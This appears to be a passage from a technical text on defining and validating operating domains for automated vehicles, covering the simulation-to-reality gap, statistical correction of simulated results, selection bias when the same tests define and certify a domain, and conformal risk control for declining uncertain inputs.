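One slice that Zhang and colleagues confirmed was "bicycle partially occluded by a person". To improve the detector on this slice, they searched the training images for the same pattern and gave the matching images more weight in further training. The detector's average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after further training on all bicycle images without the extra weight. These figures cover all bicycles, so a developer would still have to measure performance on the partly hidden ones separately.

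If the weakness remained, the developer could describe it with a new attribute, such as the share of a bicycle that people block from the camera's view. Tests at different values might show that detection is reliable until 40% of the bicycle is hidden. Road recordings would show how often the vehicle meets such bicycles, which the developer must know to calculate the risk.

Turning the slice into an excluded condition is harder, because a vehicle can't stop people from standing in front of bicycles. The developer would have to exclude places or times in which this is common. Suppose 80% of such encounters happen on streets around schools and stations, which account for 10% of driving. Excluding those streets would remove a tenth of the driving and still leave a fifth of the encounters. By contrast, in an example from Johnson and colleagues, a company whose model misses stop signs in snow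 could delay its launch in snowy regions.

A runtime monitor could also use the slice as a signal, but if the detector misses a bicycle, its output can't show that the bicycle is partly hidden. The monitor would need another sensor or an indirect cue, such as a crowd beside a cycle lane. The vehicle could then slow down without leaving its domain.

### Slices that cannot be domain limits

The people who approve a domain limit have to be able to understand it, and the vehicle has to be able to apply it. A regulator can't read a slice that exists only as a cluster of embeddings, and test engineers can't collect new examples of it. Text descriptions don't always help. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on a model that often failed to recognise people wearing hats, one of the descriptions it produced for the weakest slice was "a photo of the vocalist person", which doesn't mention hats.

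A slice can also have a clear description that the vehicle can't use. Domino assigns an image to a slice partly by the image's true label, which isn't available on the road. "Pedestrians whom the detector misses" is clear, but the vehicle can't tell when it has met one. Another sensor might detect the purple coupé at the wrong angle, but a car's angle changes within seconds, too quickly for a handover to a person. Developers can use such slices for retraining, and a monitor may be able to use an embedding that nobody can put into words, but neither use sets a limit on the declared domain.

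Low sun meets both criteria, because the vehicle can calculate the sun's height and direction from its position, its heading and the time, even before the trip begins. If the motorway feature's developers found a weakness in low sun through slice discovery and confirmed it with new tests, they could exclude low sun from the domain, and the commuter who drives west every evening would then have to take over when the sun is low.

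## Whether a boundary found in simulation holds on real roads

Searching simulated scenarios finds the performance boundary of a simulated vehicle. The real vehicle may fail sooner, later or for other reasons, a difference engineers call the reality gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They describe how it can give testers false confidence, when a vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality, or a false alarm, when the vehicle fails only in simulation. False confidence puts unsafe conditions inside the operating domain, while false alarms exclude conditions the vehicle could handle.

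### Three sources of error

Simulated sensor data can differ from real data in ways that change a network's decisions. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports a test in which the same planner received real camera images and then versions of them from four simulators. Its minimum time to collision was 3.5 seconds with the real images and 2.4 to 3.3 seconds with the simulated ones. If at least 3 seconds were required, the planner would pass with the real images and in one simulator but fail in the other three. *RECAST* (2026) also found that one planner's results depended on how the simulator drew other vehicles.

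Some recent simulators produce images very close to real ones. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a planner made the same go-or-stop decision on simulated images as on the originals in 99.0% of frames. But it replans every 0.53 seconds, or about 19 times in ten seconds. If disagreements were independent, 17% of ten-second drives would contain at least one.

Simulated vehicles and people may also behave unrealistically. In the simulations in *Beyond the Benchmark*, other road users follow their recorded paths, so a driver behind would not brake if the automated vehicle slowed down unexpectedly. A simulation can also model the automated vehicle's physics incorrectly, for instance by making it brake or turn more sharply than the real car.

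Even if sensors and behaviour are simulated perfectly, the scenario's parameters may misdescribe the road. Suppose a weather station reports 3 mm/h of rain, averaged over an hour in which short bursts reached 8 mm/h. The motorway feature's limit is 109 km/h at 3 mm/h but 74 km/h at 8 mm/h, so a developer who simulates steady rain at 3 mm/h would set the limit 35 km/h too high for those bursts.

Researchers have studied some of these errors more than others. Of the 235 studies in the review, 84 dealt only with perception and 51 only with the scenario, while none set out to study errors in how the vehicle estimates its own position. Only three measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, although a developer needs to know whether an error in the sensor data changes the safety outcome.

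### The right average with the wrong boundary

Suppose the motorway feature's boundary in simulation is $v + 7r = 130$, as before, but on real roads the feature fails above 95 km/h regardless of how hard it rains. Each test gives a clear pass or fail, and the developers spread their tests evenly over the rectangle of rain and speed. Half of the tests fail in simulation and half fail on the road, so the simulator gives the right failure rate even though its boundary is wrong.

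The simulator's boundary is badly wrong, even though its overall pass rate matches the road's. The rates match because an eighth of the scenarios pass only in simulation and another eighth pass only on the road. A quarter of the region that passes in simulation is unsafe on the road, including fast driving in dry weather or light rain, where a motorway feature would probably spend much of its time.

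Developers can tell whether a boundary found in simulation holds on real roads only by running the same scenarios in both settings and counting each kind of disagreement separately. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting all four combinations of pass and fail in simulation and on the road, and separating routine scenarios from those near the limit. Separating them matters because two simulators could both match real-road results on thousands of easy scenarios and still put the boundary in different places.

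### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated cases on a test track in California. Their car, which ran the open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at an intersection where a pedestrian started to cross, paused in the road and then walked on. They simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario in a detailed digital copy of the track, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before pausing and how long the pause lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulations.

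They then selected seven cases and ran each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Safe, but with parameters close to unsafe cases | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was right in 62.5% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe, one of which ended with the car hitting the dummy, and in 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe. The 93.3% is encouraging but comes from only 15 runs. Even if those runs were independent, one failure in 15 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

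The only case wrongly predicted to be safe had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation, more than the 5.45 metres of one of the two cases in the safest group. On the track, the car once came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The simulated distance did not indicate this risk, but the case's position in the parameter space did, because unsafe cases lay nearby.

Fremont and colleagues found several possible reasons for the differences. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically, so a person started it when a timer ran out. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The simulated lidar may have produced fewer points, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings. They simulated four of the track runs again with the parameters measured on the track, but this did not remove the differences.

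The experiment also shows why paired tests are scarce. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Supporting a 1% limit in a single cell of the motorway grid would take 299 runs without a failure, or about 12 half days of driving at that rate.

### Paired tests with small cars

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran many more paired tests by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They built digital copies of the car and track and tested three lane-keeping networks. They disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each, giving 285 combinations of network, effect and strength.

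The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58% of the combinations, worse on the real track in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The real car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 combinations in which the simulated car completed the lap without leaving the track. With images deliberately altered to fool the networks, however, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and never worse in reality.

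These figures don't isolate the simulator's error, because Stocco and colleagues trained each network twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two versions. A developer who tests a single network in both settings could see a larger or smaller gap.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did test the same systems in each setting. One was a camera network trained on real images, and the other combined lidar with separate planning software. A small car had to avoid obstacles on an easy course, a harder one and one in an unfamiliar room. Besides pure simulation, the researchers tried a real car that received simulated sensor data, and a mixed setup that inserted simulated objects into real sensor data. Three of the six combinations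 of system and course produced failures:

| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Real car with simulated sensors | Real car with mixed sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Over all six combinations, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. The simulated failure rate was roughly correct overall, but the boundary was wrong, because the simulated car failed only in combinations where the real car always succeeded.

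The researchers also traced the lidar system's failures to perception error. When they gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs on the harder course, and the difference between the real and simulated paths shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulated car's steering was also inaccurate, with left turns 45% tighter than the real car's, but this did not cause the failures. Mixed sensor data reproduced the real failure counts in every combination. The samples are tiny and the cars drove slowly indoors, so the failure rates and the success of the mixed setup may not carry over to full-size vehicles on public roads.

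### Correcting many simulations with a few real tests

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of real tests, provided that its errors are measured. The usual statistical tool is the control variate, a quantity that is easy to measure and that rises and falls with the one of interest. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to driving. Developers run $n$ scenarios both on the road, with results $F_i$, and in simulation, with results $G_i$. They run another $k$ scenarios only in simulation, with results $G'_j$, and estimate the real average as

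$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

The factor $\beta$ determines how much weight the simulations get. Suppose that the smallest gap to another vehicle averages 2.6 metres on the road and 3.0 metres in simulation across 100 paired tests, and 3.2 metres across 10,000 further simulations. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate is 2.6 − 3.0 + 3.2 = 2.8 metres, and the simulator's constant bias of 0.4 metres cancels out.

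With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the $n$ real tests alone, falls by the factor

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 would make the 100 paired tests as informative as about 500 unpaired real ones. A correlation of 0.3 would make them worth only 110.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 138 real drives through intersections, simulated reconstructions of those drives, and 781 further simulations. When they estimated the closest distance to another vehicle, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. They calculate that matching this precision with real drives alone would take 807 drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3%.

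Prediction-powered inference has the same structure, but uses a prediction in place of the control variate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses it to combine a few paired robot trials with many simulations. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, remove the need for pairs. They train a network to predict real results from data such as those from other cities or earlier versions of the driving system, then correct its average error with real tests held out from training. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4%.

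All these methods assume that the real tests and the additional scenarios are random samples of the driving the developer wants to assess. Tests from an adaptive search break this assumption, so developers would have to reweight them. Pass-or-fail results are also hard to use when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 paired tests contain no real failure, in which case developers can't learn from them how real failures relate to simulated ones.

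These methods estimate an average, which is their main limitation for an operating domain. In the example where the feature fails above 95 km/h on real roads, the real and simulated averages are equal, so the correction is zero and the boundary stays wrong. Developers could correct each part of the attribute space separately, but 138 pairs for each of the motorway grid's 35 cells would require 4,830 real drives. They could instead model the simulator's error as a smooth function of rain and speed, much as the multi-fidelity surrogates did for coarse simulations.

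Uncertainty in a network's simulated predictions can help testers choose which cases to run on a real track. In Stocco and colleagues' experiment, about half of the 86 combinations that passed in simulation had above-median uncertainty. Running only those on the real track would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

### Setting a safety margin

Suppose paired tests show that the motorway feature's real failures begin 10 km/h earlier than the simulated ones at every rain level. The boundary moves from $v + 7r = 130$ to $v + 7r = 120$. On a dry road, the range of safe speeds above 60 km/h shrinks from 70 km/h to 60. The heaviest rain in which the feature can drive at 60 km/h falls in the same proportion, from 10 mm/h to about 8.6. Both sides of the triangular region are now 60/70 of their former length, so its area is

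$$\left(\frac{60}{70}\right)^2 \approx 73\%$$

of the simulated area. If the developers kept the simulated boundary, 27% of their domain would be unsafe.

Real errors vary from test to test. Suppose the developers compare the feature's highest safe speed in simulation and on the road 19 times, and the simulated limit is too high by 10 km/h on average and by 14 km/h at most. Subtracting the average would leave roughly half of the limits too high. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the first 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest, so a margin of 14 km/h has a 95% chance of being enough. Lowering a simulated limit of 70 km/h by this margin reduces the region to $(56/70)^2$, or 64%, of its simulated area.

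Fremont and colleagues' track results suggest that such a margin could rule out far more cases. In 17 of their 23 runs the car stayed further from the pedestrian than in simulation, and the minimum distance averaged 5.65 metres on the track, compared with 4.10 metres for the same cases in simulation. A correction based on the average would therefore widen the safe region. But in the worst run the car came 3.91 metres closer than in simulation. A margin that covered this run would require a simulated distance of 6.41 metres, and none of the seven cases reached that, including the two in the safest group. When results vary this much, better track equipment or a better simulator may help more than a wider margin.

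A margin can also fail in conditions that the paired tests did not cover. If the 19 comparisons were run in rain of up to 4 mm/h, they don't measure errors in heavier rain. At 6 mm/h, the simulated limit is 88 km/h and the margin lowers it to 74 km/h. If spray from other vehicles raises the simulator's error to 20 km/h there, the real limit is 68 km/h, and the domain permits speeds up to 6 km/h above it. The 95% applies only to further tests like the first 19, and even among those it holds on average, not for every condition. Retraining the driving system or changing the simulator can also alter the errors, so developers may need new paired tests after either.

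### What the UN rules ask of a simulation

A forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026. The proposal for those rules, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to validate a system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, so simulated results alone are not enough. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains how to apply the requirements, and includes frameworks for judging whether a simulation is credible. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service. Under that approach, much depends on how well the manufacturer argues that its simulation is accurate enough for each claim.

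UN guidelines on testing methods recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared, according to the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also checks simulation models against physical tests, but its procedure permits idealised perception. A simulation that passes this check could still miss failures like those of the small lidar car. Those failures disappeared once the planner received the obstacles' true positions.

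For the motorway feature, the recommendation on extrapolation applies to all rain above 4 mm/h. The developers would have to explain why they expect the simulator's errors to be no larger in heavier rain, run paired tests in those conditions, or end the domain at 4 mm/h.

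## When the same test results both define the domain and prove it safe

Once developers have drawn a region from test results, their safety case needs evidence that the system is safe inside it. The easiest evidence to get is the results they already have, but using them twice causes two problems. The first is selection bias, because conditions that developers kept for their good scores look safer than they are. The second is circularity, because saying the system is safe inside its domain means little if the domain is defined as wherever the system was safe. New tests deal with the selection bias, but they help with the circularity only if developers fix the region before running them.

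### Why the best-scoring conditions look too good

Suppose developers divide the attribute space into a 10 by 10 grid and run 100 random scenarios in each cell. The limit is a 1% failure rate, but the true rate is 2% in every cell. The chance that a cell shows no failures is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 13\%,$$

so about 13 cells look perfect. If the developers make these cells the domain, they have 1,300 tests without a failure. For a region chosen in advance, that would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.23%. Another 1,300 tests in the same cells would produce about 26 failures.

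A looser rule has the same fault. If the developers keep every cell with at most one failure, about 40 cells qualify, and the measured failure rate in those cells is 0.67%, a third of the true rate. Including the discarded cells would have exposed the problem, since the whole grid had about 200 failures in 10,000 tests, or about 2%.

The bias is smaller when conditions really differ. If half the cells have a failure rate of 0.1% and the other half 2%, most cells with no test failures belong to the better half, though about one in eight still exceeds the limit. Selection can also make cells look worse than they are. In the uniform grid, about five cells would have five or more failures, making their failure rate look at least two and a half times its true value. Excluding them would reduce service for no benefit. The same applies to weak slices that a program finds by searching thousands of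 label combinations.

Medical researchers face this problem when they look for a group of patients who benefit from a drug. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2025) repeats the statisticians Senn and Harrell's comparison of choosing the group after seeing the results to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of naming a horse.

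### Noise limits drawn and defended with the same clips

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) propose using the same test results to define a driving model's domain and to prove it safe. They tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images and explains it in words, on 1,996 recorded clips. Each clip was run in its original form and with eight kinds of damage to the images, including random noise at levels from 10 to 70. They defined the safe noise limit as the highest level at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its error on clean images. The limit was 50 for all clips together, but 70 for four of the six situation types with enough clips.

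Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose writing the separate limits into the ODD. They also list those limits as evidence in a safety argument that the model behaves acceptably within its ODD, so they use the same 15,968 pairs of clip and damage both to set the ODD's limits and to support the safety argument.

Some of the limits are fragile. Among the clips that fitted one of the named situations, the average error at level 70 was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the allowed maximum of 2.209, so the overall limit stayed at 50. When the researchers resampled the clips 10,000 times, the limit for intersections came out at 70 in only 58% of the samples. They call the analysis exploratory and not a compliance procedure, which seems right. For a safety case, they would need to fix the limits first, then test them on new clips.

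### What new tests cost

As calculated earlier, one cell needs 299 failure-free tests. But if 100 cells all have failure rates just above 1%, about five will pass that test by luck. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of comparisons. Each of 100 cells then has a permitted chance of 0.05%, and the number of failure-free tests has to satisfy

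$$0.99^n \le 0.0005,$$

which gives $n = 757$.

Developers can run fewer tests by using a first round to pick candidates and a second, held-out round to confirm them. They then have to correct only for the number of candidates, because the second round played no part in choosing them. With 13 candidates, each needs 554 new tests.

| Plan | Total tests | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
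| 100 tests per cell, keep the 13 perfect cells | 10,000 | Nothing reliable |
| 299 tests per cell | 29,900 | That one cell meets the limit, if considered alone |
| 757 tests per cell | 75,700 | All the cells that pass meet the limit |
| 100 per cell, then 554 new tests in each of 13 cells | 17,202 | All the cells that pass meet the limit |
| 100 per cell, then 299 new tests spread over the 13 cells | 10,299 | The 13 cells meet the limit on average |

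The cheapest valid plan supports only a claim about the average, which can hide a bad cell.

Strict tests also reject good conditions. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, and a 22% chance of passing 757. Running 473 tests and allowing one failure supports the same claim as 299 tests with none, and raises this cell's chance of passing to 76%. But the developers have to choose the plan before they start. If they plan 299 tests, see one failure and then extend the series to 473, a cell with a failure rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

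New tests must also use newly drawn scenarios. If a simulator gives the same result every time, rerunning the old scenarios would reproduce every lucky pass, even if an outside laboratory ran them. Independent testing works better when the outside body draws its own scenarios and keeps them secret, so that developers can't adjust the system or the domain to fit them. This is expensive, however, and developers learn little from a secret test about why the system failed. Under the new UN rules, manufacturers do the testing and supply structured evidence, and their safety processes are audited, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Much of the evidence will therefore come from the company that defined the domain.

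An assumption can replace some of the tests. Müller and colleagues want a method for choosing which patients can safely go without monitoring after a dose, with only a small chance of selecting anyone whose risk is too high. They cite a proof that, for continuous attributes, any method that guarantees this under every possible pattern of risk will usually select almost nobody. One reason is that a narrow spike of risk could lie between any two observations. Assuming only that risk changes smoothly isn't enough either. *Optimal subgroup selection* (2021) shows that, if nobody knows how smoothly it changes, a method with this guarantee can do no better than one that ignores the data.

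*Isotonic subgroup selection* (2023) proves that it is enough to assume risk moves in only one direction as each condition increases. If the motorway feature's failure rate never falls as rain or speed increases, then 299 failure-free tests at 4 mm/h and 90 km/h also cover all lighter rain and lower speeds. This assumption greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but it may be false. If low sun causes failures and mostly occurs in dry weather, the feature could fail more often on a dry evening than in drizzle.

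### How a test set wears out

Once developers use held-out data to make choices, their system's score on those data can be too high. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on fresh data. They then built a classifier from the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training data, counting only those whose correlation was also strong, and had the same sign, in the held-out data. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data. Engineers make the same mistake when they check a proposed speed limit against held-out tests, adjust it and then report the score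 on those tests.

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts query held-out data without seeing it directly. To use it for a driving domain, the developers submit a region, and the algorithm compares the region's failure rate in the exploratory tests with its rate in the held-out tests. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the exploratory rate, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tests. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the developers need new data.

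In the experiment, the threshold was four percentage points, so a reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much, which is far too large an error for a 1% failure limit. The achievable error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 400 times as many, or 4 million held-out tests.

Revealing only pass or fail works better for a small number of attempts. Dwork and colleagues' other method, SparseValidate, also limits answers to yes or no. If a team learns only that each attempt failed, the details of the held-out results can't influence its next proposal, and a Bonferroni correction for the number of attempts is enough. With five attempts allowed, a region would need 459 tests without a failure to pass. This protection ends once someone watches a recording of a failure and moves the boundary to exclude it. Calibration sets,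 which the next section covers, need the same care.

### When "safe inside its domain" cannot be false

Some descriptions of an ODD make safety part of the definition. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an automotive standards body, describes an ODD as the environment "in which a vehicle can drive safely". Guidance on safety cases from the University of York defines the operating domain as the scope in which a system "can be demonstrated to be acceptably safe". Taken literally, these descriptions make every vehicle safe inside its domain, because if a vehicle crashes in drizzle, drizzle counts as outside its domain.

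Critics can therefore charge that a manufacturer is free to exclude from the ODD the conditions in which its vehicles fail. It usually has the opportunity because it writes the ODD, and DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes US policy to that effect. The manufacturer also has a motive, since Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. The newsletter article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* complains that public relations too often uses the phrase "edge case" to deflect attention from failures.

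Developers can avoid this circularity by using test results to *find* a region but not to *define* it. The condition $v + 7r \le 130$ depends only on speed and rain, so anyone can check whether a scenario is inside the region before knowing how it ends. Suppose the developers freeze this region, claim that the feature fails in at most 1% of scenarios there, and run 299 new tests. If the feature fails in nine of them, the claim has failed, and the developers can't defend it by reclassifying those nine scenarios as outside the region.

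This reply is convincing if the developers also fix everything else they could later change to make the claim hold, including the performance requirement, the mix of scenarios and the rule for discarding invalid runs. They also need to fix the software version, because an update can invalidate earlier tests. The domain's wording has to be precise too, since a term like "good weather" lets the manufacturer decide after a crash whether the weather was good.

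Freezing the region still doesn't stop a manufacturer from choosing an easy one. New tests can confirm the claim about the region, but they can't show that the region is worth driving in.

### Restricting the domain until it passes

Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from York, that further restrictions may be necessary if developers can't demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions. *Risk Management Core* (2023) likewise includes changes to the ODD among the possible measures for reducing risk, followed by a new risk analysis. Such restrictions are reasonable, because a vehicle whose cameras can't cope with low sun shouldn't drive in it. But each restriction also gives developers another chance to fit the domain to the test results.

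The remaining cells can pass after only one round of exclusions. In the grid where every cell has a 2% failure rate, suppose the developers run four tests per cell. About eight of the 400 tests fail, and the developers exclude the roughly eight cells where they occurred. That leaves about 92 cells with about 368 passed tests, more than the 299 required, although their true failure rate is still 2%.

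Running new tests after every restriction is much better, but with unlimited attempts, a region that isn't safe enough will eventually pass by chance. If each new region has a true failure rate of 1% and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed after 14 rounds is 51%. Developers can keep this chance from exceeding 5%, however many rounds they run, by dividing the 5% among the rounds, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first three rounds then need 368, 437 and 505 failure-free tests, and each later round needs about 69 more than the one before.

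Developers can also validly use one set of tests both to restrict the domain and to prove it safe, if they look at the results in the right order. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method for doing this in drug trials and similar problems. Applied to driving, it starts with the whole attribute space and hides the test results. An algorithm checks whether the hidden results are good enough to pass, using a small part of the permitted chance of error. If they aren't, the developers remove a small region where they expect failures, based on prior knowledge or a small initial sample. They can never restore a region they have removed, but they may look at its results and use them to decide what to remove next. The tests in the remaining region can still be used to check it, because nobody used their results to draw it.

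In ordinary debugging, engineers look at the failures inside the region and then cut them out. Chiseling doesn't allow this, but it wastes less data than reserving a fixed share for confirmation. In one simulated trial with 1,500 participants, its best average score, on a measure that combines the selected group's size and benefit, was 38% higher. For an operating domain, one drawback is that the guarantee covers the average over the region, not each condition. Another is that the method needs randomly drawn tests, so results from an adaptive search wouldn't qualify without further work.

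Developers can check whether a restriction reflects a real weakness by running new tests in the conditions they excluded. In the earlier example of the motorway feature on dry roads, a thousand new tests in low sun would give about 41 failures and a thousand without it about one, which would justify the exclusion. If tests in the excluded conditions fail no more often than the rest, the restriction removed only failures that happened there by chance. A physical explanation for the failures also helps, though engineers can usually think of one after seeing the results.

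### Domains that are useless or dangerous to leave

Cheng and colleagues never count an empty region as an error, since it contains no false claim of benefit. Similarly, a vehicle with an empty domain would never crash. Developers should therefore set a minimum size for the domain before testing, such as one that allows at least 60% of the intended trips. Whole trips are a better measure than distance, because a shuttle whose domain includes 99% of its route but excludes one junction can't complete a single journey.

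HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) proposes that developers define a target operating domain, which names the actual routes or areas of the deployment, alongside the ODD, which records the design intent. A company that excluded low sun from its ODD would then have to explain how it would serve those routes in the evening.

Leaving even a useful domain can be dangerous. Koopman and Widen argue that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate for a vehicle without a driver, because the vehicle has to enforce those limits itself and respond safely when events force it outside them. One of their examples is a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast. Suppose the motorway feature is travelling at 100 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h, well inside the boundary $v + 7r = 130$, when a cloudburst raises the rain to 8 mm/h. The highest permitted speed falls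 to 74 km/h. Slowing to that speed at a gentle one metre per second squared takes about seven seconds, and the feature is outside its domain until it gets there. Above 10 mm/h it would have to hand over or stop.

Developers who exclude heavy rain therefore still have to test in it, at least long enough to show that the vehicle can get out safely. This removes some of the benefit of excluding conditions in which the vehicle fails. Hawkins asks for evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The University of York's guidance includes a separate claim in the safety case for operation outside the domain.

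Stopping isn't always safe. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, but they delayed and distracted responders. On another occasion, a line of taxis was stranded, reportedly because a concert elsewhere had overloaded the mobile network.

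A tighter domain usually means more exits, so restricting the domain can make a vehicle more dangerous overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a restriction halves dangerous failures inside the domain from 2 to 1 per 100,000 km but raises emergency stops from 1 to 10. If one stop in five creates a danger about as severe as one of those failures, the total number of dangerous events rises from 2.2 to 3 per 100,000 km. Tests inside the domain would show only the improvement, so the developers have to count failures during and after an exit towards the same limit as failures inside the domain.

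## Declining uncertain cases with a statistical guarantee

Excluding a condition from the operating domain also excludes many inputs that the model would have handled well. With selective prediction, the model instead accepts each input it will probably get right and declines the others, whatever the conditions. Statistical methods can limit how often the accepted predictions are wrong, but they depend on an assumption that driving data often violate.

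### Scores, thresholds and regions of input space

A selective model gives each input $x$ a confidence score $g(x)$, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer. It accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold $t$. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{acceptance rate} = P(g(x) \ge t), \qquad \text{error rate among accepted inputs} = P(\text{wrong} \mid g(x) \ge t).$$

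Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images. With one threshold, it accepts 800 images, 8 of them wrong, so the acceptance rate is 80% and the error rate among accepted images is 1%. The 200 declined images include 42 errors and 158 correct answers. A stricter threshold would usually accept fewer errors but decline more correct answers.

The threshold also defines a competence region, which *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) describes as the set of all inputs whose score is on the acceptable side of the threshold. This region lies in the space of images and need not match any list of road conditions. Two frames from the same drive, in the same rain and at the same speed, can fall on opposite sides of the threshold if spray hides a car in one of them.

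Such a region can exclude dangers that nobody listed. If low sun lowers the network's confidence, the threshold will reject many of the affected images even if the developers never recorded the sun's position. But, like a cluster of embeddings, the region can't be written down as a domain limit. A passenger also can't plan a trip around it, because the vehicle can check whether an image is inside only after the camera has taken it. So a threshold can supplement a declared domain but not replace it.

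### The calibration rule

Developers could choose the threshold by eye, but then they would have no guarantee about future inputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that provides one. It needs $n$ held-out examples, called the calibration set, and a loss $L_i$ for each that lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The developers then pick the least strict threshold that satisfies

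$$\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the expected loss for the next input.

For example, the loss could be 1 when the model accepts an input and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 1% and 999 calibration examples, the sum of the losses plus 1, divided by 1,000, must not exceed 0.01, so the threshold may let through at most 9 errors.

The extra 1 stands for the next input, which the rule counts as an error in advance because nobody knows the outcome yet. Among all 1,000 examples, including the new one, there are then at most 10 errors. If the new example is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being one of the errors is at most 10 in 1,000. (The full proof also has to allow for the developers choosing the threshold without the new example, and for that step it needs a loss that never rises as the threshold tightens.)

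The "equally likely" step assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. The rule requires no other assumptions about the data and none about the model, so its guarantee holds even for a bad network, though it may then decline nearly every input.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, is a special case. The model gives a set of possible answers, such as "car or van", instead of a single answer, and the loss is 1 if the set leaves out the correct answer. The kernel method for drawing a domain around recorded data uses the same rule, with a loss of 1 for each valid condition that the region excludes. With a 10% limit and 999 records, the region may exclude up to 99 of them, so the threshold is the 100th-lowest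 affinity.

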